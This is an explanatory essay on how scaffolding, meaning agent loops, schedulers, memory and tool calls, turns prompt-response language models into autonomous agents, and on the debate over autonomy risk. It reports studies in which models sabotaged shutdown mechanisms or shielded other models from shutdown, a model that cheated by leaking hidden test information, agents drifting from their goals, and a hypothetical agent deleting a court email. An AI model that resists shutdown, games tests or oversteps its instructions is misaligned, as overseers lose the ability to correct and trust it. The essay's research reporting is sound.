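# How persistent scaffolding changes the risks of language models that only respond to prompts

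## What is a language model without its scaffold, and what does the scaffold add?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. By itself, a language model is reactive, meaning it computes only when something sends it an input and keeps nothing once the reply is complete. Since 2023, developers have put more and more software around their models. This software, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, builds the model's inputs, carries out actions such as running a command or sending an email, and decides when to call the model again. A persistent scaffold also keeps records and can start new work after a task or conversation has ended, so the system can pursue a goal for days without a person starting each step.

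People who work on AI safety disagree about how much a scaffold changes a language model's risks. On one common view, a model that only answers prompts cannot act on its own and so poses no autonomy risk, meaning no risk of harm from actions that no person ordered or approved. People can easily talk past each other here because the word "model" has two uses, and a claim that is true in one sense may be false in the other. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, complains that people say "large language model" both for the bare next-word predictor and for whole applications such as ChatGPT.

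### One call, from start to finish

Without its scaffold, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program cuts the text into tokens before each call. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and a little to words like "a" or "located". Shanahan describes this function as completely passive and says it "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system".

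To get a text out of the function, some other code has to draw one token according to those probabilities, add it to the end of the input, and run the function again on the longer sequence. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the mathematics behind this. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

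$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A function that only rates the next token can therefore write an essay if something keeps calling it. Sampling continues until it produces a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit the caller has set. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call Claude from their own programs, includes a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for "ant" in which the limit is set to one token. Claude returns the letter C, along with a code showing that the limit ended the reply.

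When the call ends, the model's weights, the numbers set during training, are unchanged. The provider may well keep a copy of the exchange (OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default), but the copy doesn't affect a later call unless a program puts it into the input.

### A chat is a loop that a person closes

A chatbot can refer back to what its user wrote ten minutes ago because the chat program resends the whole conversation with each new message. In an example from Anthropic, a request containing only a greeting comes to 12 tokens. The follow-up request, which contains the greeting, Claude's answer and a new question, comes to 30. Developers can even write the earlier "answers" themselves. The model then continues a conversation it took no part in, since it has no record of its own to check the transcript against.

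Providers have started to take over some of this bookkeeping. OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless", but it lets developers send a new message with a reference to a stored conversation. Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The storage is still outside the model. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input, because the model has to process them along with the new message. The context window also limits how long a conversation can grow. It is the maximum number of tokens in one request, including the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before replying.

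Even a plain chatbot has a small scaffold. Shanahan divides it into an inner loop, which samples tokens until the reply is finished, and an outer loop, which alternates between the user's messages and the replies. The outer loop can't continue without the user, so if the last reply proposed a plan and the user shuts the laptop, nothing further happens. The user can also read each reply before the model generates the next one, which is a real safeguard if they do read it.

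### Adding the parts one at a time

In the simplest form of an email assistant, a person pastes a message into a chat window, asks for a reply, copies the reply into a mail program and sends it. The additions described below do not change the model.

1. With tool calls, the scaffold treats certain text from the model as an action and carries it out, for example by searching the mailbox or sending a message. The assistant can now send the answer itself, where before it could only supply the wording.
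2. With an agent loop, the scaffold feeds the result of each action back to the model and calls it again, until the model returns a final answer with no further action in it. From one request the assistant can now find an old thread, open the invoice attached to it, notice that the amount is wrong and write to the sender, with each step depending on what the last one turned up.
3. A scheduler starts the assistant every half hour with a fixed instruction to check for new mail. It can now deal with messages while its owner is asleep, and nobody has to type anything.
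4. With persistent memory, the assistant writes notes to a file and the scaffold puts them into the input the next time it starts. It can now chase a supplier on Thursday about a promise made on Monday, which would otherwise have left no trace in Thursday's input.
5. With several instances, the scaffold runs many copies of the model at once, each with its own transcript, and an orchestrator (a program, or another copy) divides the work among them. The assistant can now go through a thousand messages in parallel, and one copy can check a draft that another has written.

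An instance is one running copy of a model with its own transcript. A run is one stretch of work, from the event that activates the agent to the point where it stops. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up and holds its accounts. The agent is the model and its scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and the model working together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. Anthropic, however, treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for questions of risk because careless mistakes in either the instructions or the loop can do damage.

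Of the additions, the scheduler does the most to change what "only answers prompts" implies. After step 3, the model still only answers prompts, computing a reply to an input and then stopping, as it did in the chat window. But a timer now supplies the input, so the phrase no longer implies that a person is waiting for the reply. The system can act unattended only when the parts are combined. A scheduler without tool calls would only fill a log with text that nobody may ever read, and memory without a scheduler gives a chatbot that can use facts about its user but still waits for a message.

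### Long runs, long-running processes and lasting identities

*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) separates three meanings of "long-running" that engineers tend to mix up. The first is a single piece of work with many dependent steps, such as sorting ten years of mail into folders in an afternoon. Success depends mostly on the model, because it has to recover from mistakes it made many steps earlier. The second is a program that stays up for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times. Most of the engineering is in the scaffold, and each call can be trivial, as in a monitor that labels each incoming message as urgent or not. The third is persistent agency, where the agent has an identity that outlives any one task and builds up memory over time.

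An agent of this last kind can be inactive for most of its existence. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide to building agents on the company's servers, describes an entity that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". After about two minutes without work, the agent hibernates and uses no computing power. An alarm, a web request or an incoming email wakes it, and the platform loads its saved state and passes it the event. Cloudflare estimates that of 10,000 agents, each active 1% of the time, only about 100 will be awake at any moment.

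This makes "always-on" a slightly misleading name. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) applies it to agents that run indefinitely, "deciding how and when to act across many sessions". The research survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) instead calls an agent always-on if its behaviour depends on state from before the current task, whether or not it runs continuously. The survey's definition fits the engineering better. On Cloudflare's platform, the saved state and the schedule survive a crash or a restart, so killing the process does not end the agent, because the next alarm starts it again.

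### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

The idea of scaffolding is older than ChatGPT. In August 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted in his essay *What 2026 Looks Like* that by 2025 the excitement would be about making models "run longer in bureaucracies of various designs" rather than making them bigger. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a bureaucracy meant several agents, with one calling another and a third reviewing the work, which is basically what people now call an agent framework.

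When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it had no tools and no search, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Within months, hobbyists were building scaffolds for language models. In spring 2023 Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which took a goal from the user, had GPT-4 split it into steps, and gave the model access to files and the web. By default it asked for the user's permission before each action, but it also had a "continuous" mode that didn't ask. BabyAGI, a short script by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a list of tasks, had the model carry out the top one, and then had the model add new tasks and reorder the list. Both projects drew a great deal of attention, but they finished very little and tended to repeat themselves or stray from the goal.

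The loop first became dependable in programming, where an agent can run the tests to see whether its change worked. According to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), each company at first had to write and maintain its own loop around the model, and Anthropic later packaged the one from its coding agent, Claude Code, for others to build into their products. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, had risen from 40% to over 80% in a year. Osmani cites Anthropic's internal tests from autumn 2025, in which a Claude model coded for more than 30 hours without help and in one run produced an 11,000-line chat application.

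Assistants that stay on between tasks followed in 2026, and OpenClaw is the best-known open-source one. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it as Warelay in November 2025, and after several name changes it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It is a scaffold with no model of its own. It runs on the owner's computer, sends its model calls to Claude, a GPT model or DeepSeek, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal. The software developer Willison (2026) had his copy list its tools, which included reading and writing files, running shell commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. The project had over 114,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old, and 247,000 by early March. The mailbox assistant is one of its standard uses, and OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* recommends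 checking an inbox with a "heartbeat", which wakes the assistant every 30 minutes by default.

Large companies now sell the same parts as a service. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, launched in April 2026, combines a ready-made harness with storage, memory, permissions and scheduled runs. Google announced a comparable platform the same month. None of this takes much software, though. Osmani estimates that a developer could build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file of tasks.

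Better models must account for a good part of the progress since 2023, because the early scaffolds Auto-GPT and BabyAGI already had a loop and a way to store notes, yet got little done. Even insiders find it hard to say how much. In an interview quoted by Latent Space, Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the architecture behind today's language models, recalled a big jump over one recent winter. He could not identify the cause, because "the harness changed and a little post-training changed" and then new models arrived as well.

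### Operational autonomy and autonomy risk

Operational autonomy is a system's ability to act towards a goal without a person starting or approving each step. Philosophers often require more for autonomy, such as having goals of one's own, but an observer can judge operational autonomy by checking what starts a run and which actions need a person's consent. It comes in degrees. The mailbox assistant has almost none in chat form. With an agent loop, a person starts the run but not each step, and with a scheduler, the person starts neither. Requiring the owner to confirm every outgoing message would remove much of this autonomy without changing the model.

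Autonomy risk is the risk of harm from actions that no person ordered or approved. It depends on what the actions can affect and how predictable they are, as well as on operational autonomy. A script that backs up a disk every night has high operational autonomy but rarely hurts anyone. An assistant with access to its owner's email might forward a confidential contract to the wrong address without being asked. If the owner had told it to leak the contract, the same harm would be misuse, because a person ordered it.

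General instructions make this line hard to draw. OpenClaw's standing orders, for example, give an agent "permanent operating authority" over some type of task and go into every session automatically. Suppose a standing order tells the assistant to keep the inbox tidy, and the assistant deletes an unread email from a court. The owner neither ordered nor approved that deletion, so by the definition above it is a harm of autonomy. But a person still helped to cause it by giving the assistant a vague instruction and permission to delete.

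## Why do some people say a model that only answers prompts poses no autonomy risk?

The argument that a prompt-response model poses no autonomy risk comes in several versions, and most of them use some of the same four premises:

1. The model does nothing until someone asks it to.
2. It keeps no memory, so it cannot carry a plan from one request to the next.
3. It has no goals of its own and no wish to survive.
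4. It can only produce text.

If all four hold, a person has asked for every reply, and a person has to act on it before it can affect the world. A system without plans or wishes has no reason to look for a way around these people. Any harm would then be one that a person ordered or approved, which makes it misuse or human error rather than a harm of autonomy.

Most writers who defend these premises were arguing against the idea that language models might wipe out humanity. They could be right about extinction even if the argument fails for autonomy risk, which also includes smaller harms, such as a model deleting an email from a court.

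### Doing nothing until asked

In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), published a few months after ChatGPT's release, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that the AIs of science fiction think all the time and can decide to act, whereas a language model computes only when a person asks it for something. He argued that making one autonomous would require its owner to keep it running constantly, at great expense, and that it might still only produce more text. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks language models anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time".

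This is true of the model, but the prompt can come from a timer, as it does for the mailbox assistant. The agent doesn't need to run constantly either, since a hibernating agent can still wake up and answer an email at three in the morning. Smith came close to this point in 2023, when he wrote that people act spontaneously because sights, sounds and thoughts reach them all the time, and that engineers might one day give an AI many "senses" too. An inbox and a stream of error reports work reasonably well as such senses.

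### Keeping nothing and learning nothing

Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes current AI systems as collections of models that start up on demand for short tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. If no entity exists between tasks, nothing can be forming a plan during that time.

A more technical version of this premise is that language models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction. The University of Bath's announcement *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) makes this claim and concludes that the models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It describes a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, from Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, who ran thousands of experiments on "emergent abilities", skills that larger models show without having been trained in them. For example, models can answer questions about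 social situations, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that models know about social situations. Lu and colleagues attributed such abilities to in-context learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, combined with memory and a command of language.

In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Harish Tayyar Madabushi (2025), a co-author of the study, explains why relying on in-context learning would imply a lack of autonomy. He says that a system that completes tasks from examples needs clear and explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, and that it follows those instructions rather than working out for itself what to do.

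The Bath announcement's prediction that models were "highly unlikely" to gain complex reasoning skills has aged badly. Within a year, companies were training models on long chains of reasoning in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In May 2025, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein described the latest models as "excellent reasoners" in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*.

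The bigger gap in the argument is that a model can need instructions without being under anyone's control. A scaffold can send the same instruction every morning for a year after the person who wrote it has forgotten about it, and one instance of a model can write the instructions for another. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, made a more careful claim than the one in the announcement's opening lines. She said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", and that they only removed the evidence for one kind of threat.

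In-context learning counts against the premise about memory. A model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt can also learn one from notes that the scaffold saved on Monday and inserted into the prompt on Thursday. Events in an earlier run then change how the system behaves.

### Wanting nothing

Boudry thinks the whole debate depends on two meanings of the word "goal". He says evolved creatures have drives that apply in every situation and come with a deep impulse to stay alive, while a program's "goals" are only narrow targets that depend on context. His example, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, is a chess engine. It picks the moves most likely to win, but no chess engine has ever resisted being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry says designers should make every AI goal conditional in this way, so that it applies only while the system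 is running and new instructions always override it.

His opponents rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch anything otherwise. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, defended this view in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He said that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, even if survival wasn't one of them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in the same article that people don't work like this, since someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the resources in the world. That's a fair reply to the extreme version of the argument, but people do pursue modest subgoals, and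 usually look for another café if the first one is closed.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque, gives a deeper reason for thinking that language models want nothing. He belongs to the enactive school, which traces thinking back to the way living things keep themselves going. Its basic example is a cell, whose chemical reactions produce its own components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-creation autopoiesis. For Varela, a system is autonomous when its processes form a closed network of this kind.

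In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension in the idea. A cell has to be open to its surroundings to take in matter and energy, but it also has to close itself off to remain a separate thing. It can do both only by regulating what passes through its membrane according to its own needs and outside conditions. This makes it a very simple agent, for which some things are good and others bad. Its existence is also precarious, because each part depends on the others and on the outside world, and nothing guarantees that the arrangement will last. The cell therefore has a stake in regulating itself well.

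A language model has no such stake, because its words do not maintain it and a wrong answer doesn't damage it. Di Paolo imagines a machine that would have one, which he calls a "free artifact". It might be a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them but which can overheat when it does. If its owner gave it a job, it might ask to do it the next day. Such a robot would care about its own existence first and other people's goals second. On this view, Hinton is wrong that self-preservation can appear later as a subgoal, because it has to be a system's core concern from the start.

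This may well be right about what it takes to care about something, but software can do harm without caring about anything. A backup script that copies the wrong disk over the right one can destroy a year of work. Mitchell and Boudry both reject the idea that these systems have a survival instinct, but they accept what amounts to autonomy risk. In the same article, Mitchell says that if people let these systems loose with access to a bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". Boudry makes nearly the same concession, calling current agents a "hot mess" and advising against giving them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

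The dispute affects which harms to expect. A system with no stake in its own existence should fail in scattered, accidental ways, and it shouldn't defend itself consistently across tasks. Salib and Goldstein add that training could change this. They argue that models that learn by imitating people don't seem to maximise anything, but rewarding correct answers resembles the methods used to train game-playing systems, which found strategies no human would think of.

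### Does a model care whether it is switched off?

Boudry also wrote that today's models "remain completely indifferent to being interrupted or shut down". Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested something close to this by giving models a series of simple maths problems and warning them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown.

A reader of Boudry's essay posted the study's abstract in the comments at Human Progress. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions mostly reduced the resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to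 97%.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggested that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown without making clear which mattered more. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version 1,000 times and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Without advance notice, the model complied 7% of the time. When the instructions mentioned a possible shutdown and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When they also made clear that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, compliance reached 100%. It stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it was about to be wiped and replaced, even though a survival drive should be strongest then. The model also always complied when the shutdown came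 after the maths was finished.

I think this is fairly good evidence against a strong survival drive in that setting. Palisade's title, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks.

Palisade's clarified instructions, however, did not end the resistance in every model. The DeepMind team found its own wording more effective, but says the results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

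Boudry told the reader that behaviour this sensitive to wording looks like role-play rather than a stable drive. The reader answered that even without a stable drive, a model isn't "completely indifferent" if it sometimes prevents its shutdown. Boudry granted this but denied that the model cares.

A disagreement in the comments on the DeepMind post matters more for autonomy risk. One commenter argued that a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive in order to resist shutdown, because it can work out in each session that being shut down would interfere with its task. One of the experimenters replied that this is much less worrying than a goal that carries over between sessions, since people can put a higher-priority rule into each session's instructions. That works only if someone writes the right rule in advance. The DeepMind team classes the behaviour as an accident risk, in which unclear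 instructions lead to unintended harm, and says this matters when people build models into autonomous agents.

Later results are mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models protected other models from shutdown even when the prompts didn't stress a goal. Trying to finish a task doesn't explain that behavior very well, although imitation of human loyalty might.

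These models could interfere with a shutdown only because the test gave them tools. Without tools, they could only have written a protest.

### Producing only text

In 2023 Smith thought that being restricted to text was almost enough to rule out autonomy risk. He wrote that language models could tell a human to do something but couldn't "tell" a robot. They couldn't deal with a bank either, "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

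People then built that, and in 2026 Smith took back part of his argument in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He says he would still have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", because a chatbot is a user interface, while a language model is a technology with many other uses. He had missed that code is a language too. A model can learn to write code, often more easily than prose, because a computer can check whether the code works. A scaffold can then run that code without a person's involvement.

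Smith's new fears include misuse by people as well as AI autonomy. He worries most about a terrorist getting an AI to design viruses and break into laboratories to make them. He still thinks a robot uprising is a distant prospect, partly because an AI would need long memory, among other things, to survive without humans. But he no longer relies on the argument that a model's text has no effect beyond the screen.

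### Tool AI and agent AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that a charity hoping to make superintelligent AI safe had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool only shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's view, programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out, and a program that only displays its results has no reason to deceive anyone.

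A scaffold with tool calls turns the model's answers into actions. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said he routinely wrote something that answered a question and, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned from many errors how to do this safely, but added, "Even then I still get surprises."

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this will keep happening, for two reasons. One is economic. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time in a process, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

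$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k} \;<\; \frac{1}{h}$$

If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading firm's delay, better software can at most double the firm's speed. The better the AI gets, the more the firm gains by removing the supervisor. Gwern also doubts that the supervisor provides much protection, because people who trust a tool stop checking its answers.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will give better answers. An agent that has learned when not to act should never do worse than a tool, because it can refrain from acting and do whatever the tool does. It can also choose which data to look at and how long to work on a problem, which a tool can't.

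The economic prediction has held up well. Companies now sell loops, tools and schedules as ready-made services, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the labs' push towards agents to business sense and user demand. Karnofsky could still be right that tools are relatively safe, but this shows that people using them have to resist a strong temptation to turn them into agents.

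### Building a model that is not an agent

Some researchers want AI systems to be designed without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. The system's training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world. Users could also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that an election forecast, for example, couldn't be self-fulfilling.

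Bengio and colleagues disagree with Boudry about today's models. They think training a model to imitate humans or to earn rewards can produce unwanted goals, including self-preservation, so a developer can't assume that a language model has none.

Even a model without goals could end up inside an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail, where it estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and the system blocks the action if the risk is too high. Someone else could write a loop that asks a similar question-answering model which action would best achieve a goal and then carries out the answer, even though the model itself would still only be answering questions. Bengio and colleagues expect some operators to deploy dangerous agents on purpose, for profit or to do harm, and a safer model design doesn't rule that out.

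### Which premises describe the model?

Three of the premises describe a model accurately, but ordinary software can make them false of a deployed system. The premise about goals is harder to classify. It is a claim about what training produces, and a scaffold can give the model a task whether or not the claim is true.

| Premise | The model alone | A deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing until asked | True | A timer or an incoming email can supply the prompt |
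| It keeps no memory | True between calls | The scaffold can save notes and add them to later inputs |
| It has no goals or wish to survive | Disputed, and may depend on training | Instructions can give it a task to pursue |
| It can only produce text | True | Tool calls turn some of the text into actions |

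## How does a loop turn separate answers into sustained work on a goal?

An agent can work on a goal for hours because a short program keeps calling the model, carrying out the action in its reply and adding the result to the next input. For the mailbox assistant, a simplified version of this agent loop might look like this:

```
input = rules + request
calls = 0
repeat:
    if input is nearly too long:
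        input = rules + model(input + "Summarise the work so far")
    reply = model(input)
    calls = calls + 1
    if reply contains no tool call, or calls = 200: stop
    result = carry_out(reply)
    input = input + reply + result
```

The rules are fixed instructions that the scaffold keeps, and the request is what the owner asks for this time. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to check an invoice from a printing firm and query any mistake. On the first turn, the input contains only the rules and the request. The model replies with a tool call that searches the mailbox for the firm's name. The scaffold runs the search, finds a quote and an invoice, and adds both subject lines to the input.

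On the second turn, the model receives the request again, along with its own search and the results, and replies with a call to open both messages. The quote is for €450 and the invoice for €540. On the third turn, the input also includes these figures, and the model replies with an email asking the firm to correct the total. The scaffold sends the email and adds a confirmation to the input. The model then tells the owner what happened in a reply that contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

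As in a chat, the model can continue only because the software resends the earlier text with each call. The goal is therefore a piece of text in the input, and anything that removes or outweighs that text can change what the agent does.

The loop also adds feedback. In a single call, the model would have had to write the email without knowing either figure. If the invoice had failed to open, the loop would have added the error message to the input, and the model could have tried another way to read it.

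### What ends a run

In the example, the model ends the run by replying without a tool call. A model can do this too early, such as by reporting that it has sorted the inbox after reading only half of it. To prevent this, developers can add a check that determines whether the agent has met the goal before it can declare the task complete. If it hasn't, the work continues. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on keeping agents on course, describes this as common practice. However, the check may find a mistake only after the agent has done a lot of work.

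An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness.

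A budget is a cruder way to stop the loop, but it is harder to get around. The loop above stops after 200 calls, even if the work is unfinished. METR also limits tokens and time in its own tests, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Some developers put a second loop around the first. This outer loop restarts the agent each time it stops, until a condition is met, such as all the tests passing or the inbox being empty. A message from the model that it has finished no longer ends the work. Restarting helps with models that stop too soon, but if new mail arrives faster than the agent can process it, the inbox never empties and the work continues until the money runs out or a person intervenes.

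### The arithmetic of long tasks

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is then $p^n$. With 99% success per step, an agent completes 200 steps only about 13% of the time:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

A loop improves these odds by giving the agent a chance to notice and repair its errors. If it repairs a share $c$ of them, the chance of success becomes

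$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of damaging errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes the 200 steps about 82% of the time, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and repairs none of its errors is more likely than not to have failed by the fourteenth step. This accumulation of errors probably explains much of why Auto-GPT and BabyAGI got so little done in 2023. Later models make fewer errors and recover from more of them, and programmers' tests help by showing when something has gone wrong. Halving the rate of unrepaired errors roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap in ability.

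An agent can repair an error only if it detects the error and can still undo it. Tests usually catch broken code, but nothing in the mailbox will flag a polite email that contains the wrong figure. Once the scaffold has sent that email, the agent can't take it back.

The formula is also too simple because errors aren't independent and equally likely at every step. If they were, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks evidently require something the model can't do, and more turns of the loop won't help with those.

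### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, while a badly designed loop can run for a month without finishing anything.

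By 2026 the best agents were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

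Agents do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

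AI companies' internal figures are also lower than the benchmark suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference, the process of running a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

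The gap may arise partly because agents can find and repair fewer of their errors in ordinary work. METR's older tasks were self-contained and had clear criteria that a program could check, so an agent could find many of its own errors. Ordinary work has fewer such checks and depends more on knowledge that colleagues haven't written down.

### Does the goal survive a long run?

An agent can also carry out every step competently while moving away from what its owner asked for, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied this by having four models manage a share portfolio in a simulated stock market. The agent had fixed instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news articles and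 emails from stakeholders that pushed it towards the opposite goal, but none contained a direct instruction to switch.

Arike and colleagues compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the same share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. More forceful instructions, which called this the agent's "one and only goal", almost eliminated the drift.

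In a harder version, forceful instructions were not enough when the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions on its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents drifted more through inaction than through action, often failing to sell the polluting companies they already owned even after they had stopped buying new ones.

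When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance back to the original instruction probably doesn't explain most of it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that a model tends to continue the pattern of its own past replies, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. The same tendency might help explain why the agents of 2023 so often repeated themselves.

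Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had the newer models continue a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

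In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the fixed instructions partway through a run, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The record of their own earlier actions influenced these two models more than the new instructions did. An owner who edits a running agent's instructions therefore can't assume that the agent will follow the new ones.

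These results come from an artificial market with two opposed goals. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room and found that inherited drift depended heavily on the setting. Still, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports something similar in coding agents, which broke their fixed instructions more often when something in their surroundings appealed to a value such as security or privacy. Longer runs also increased the violations, but less consistently.

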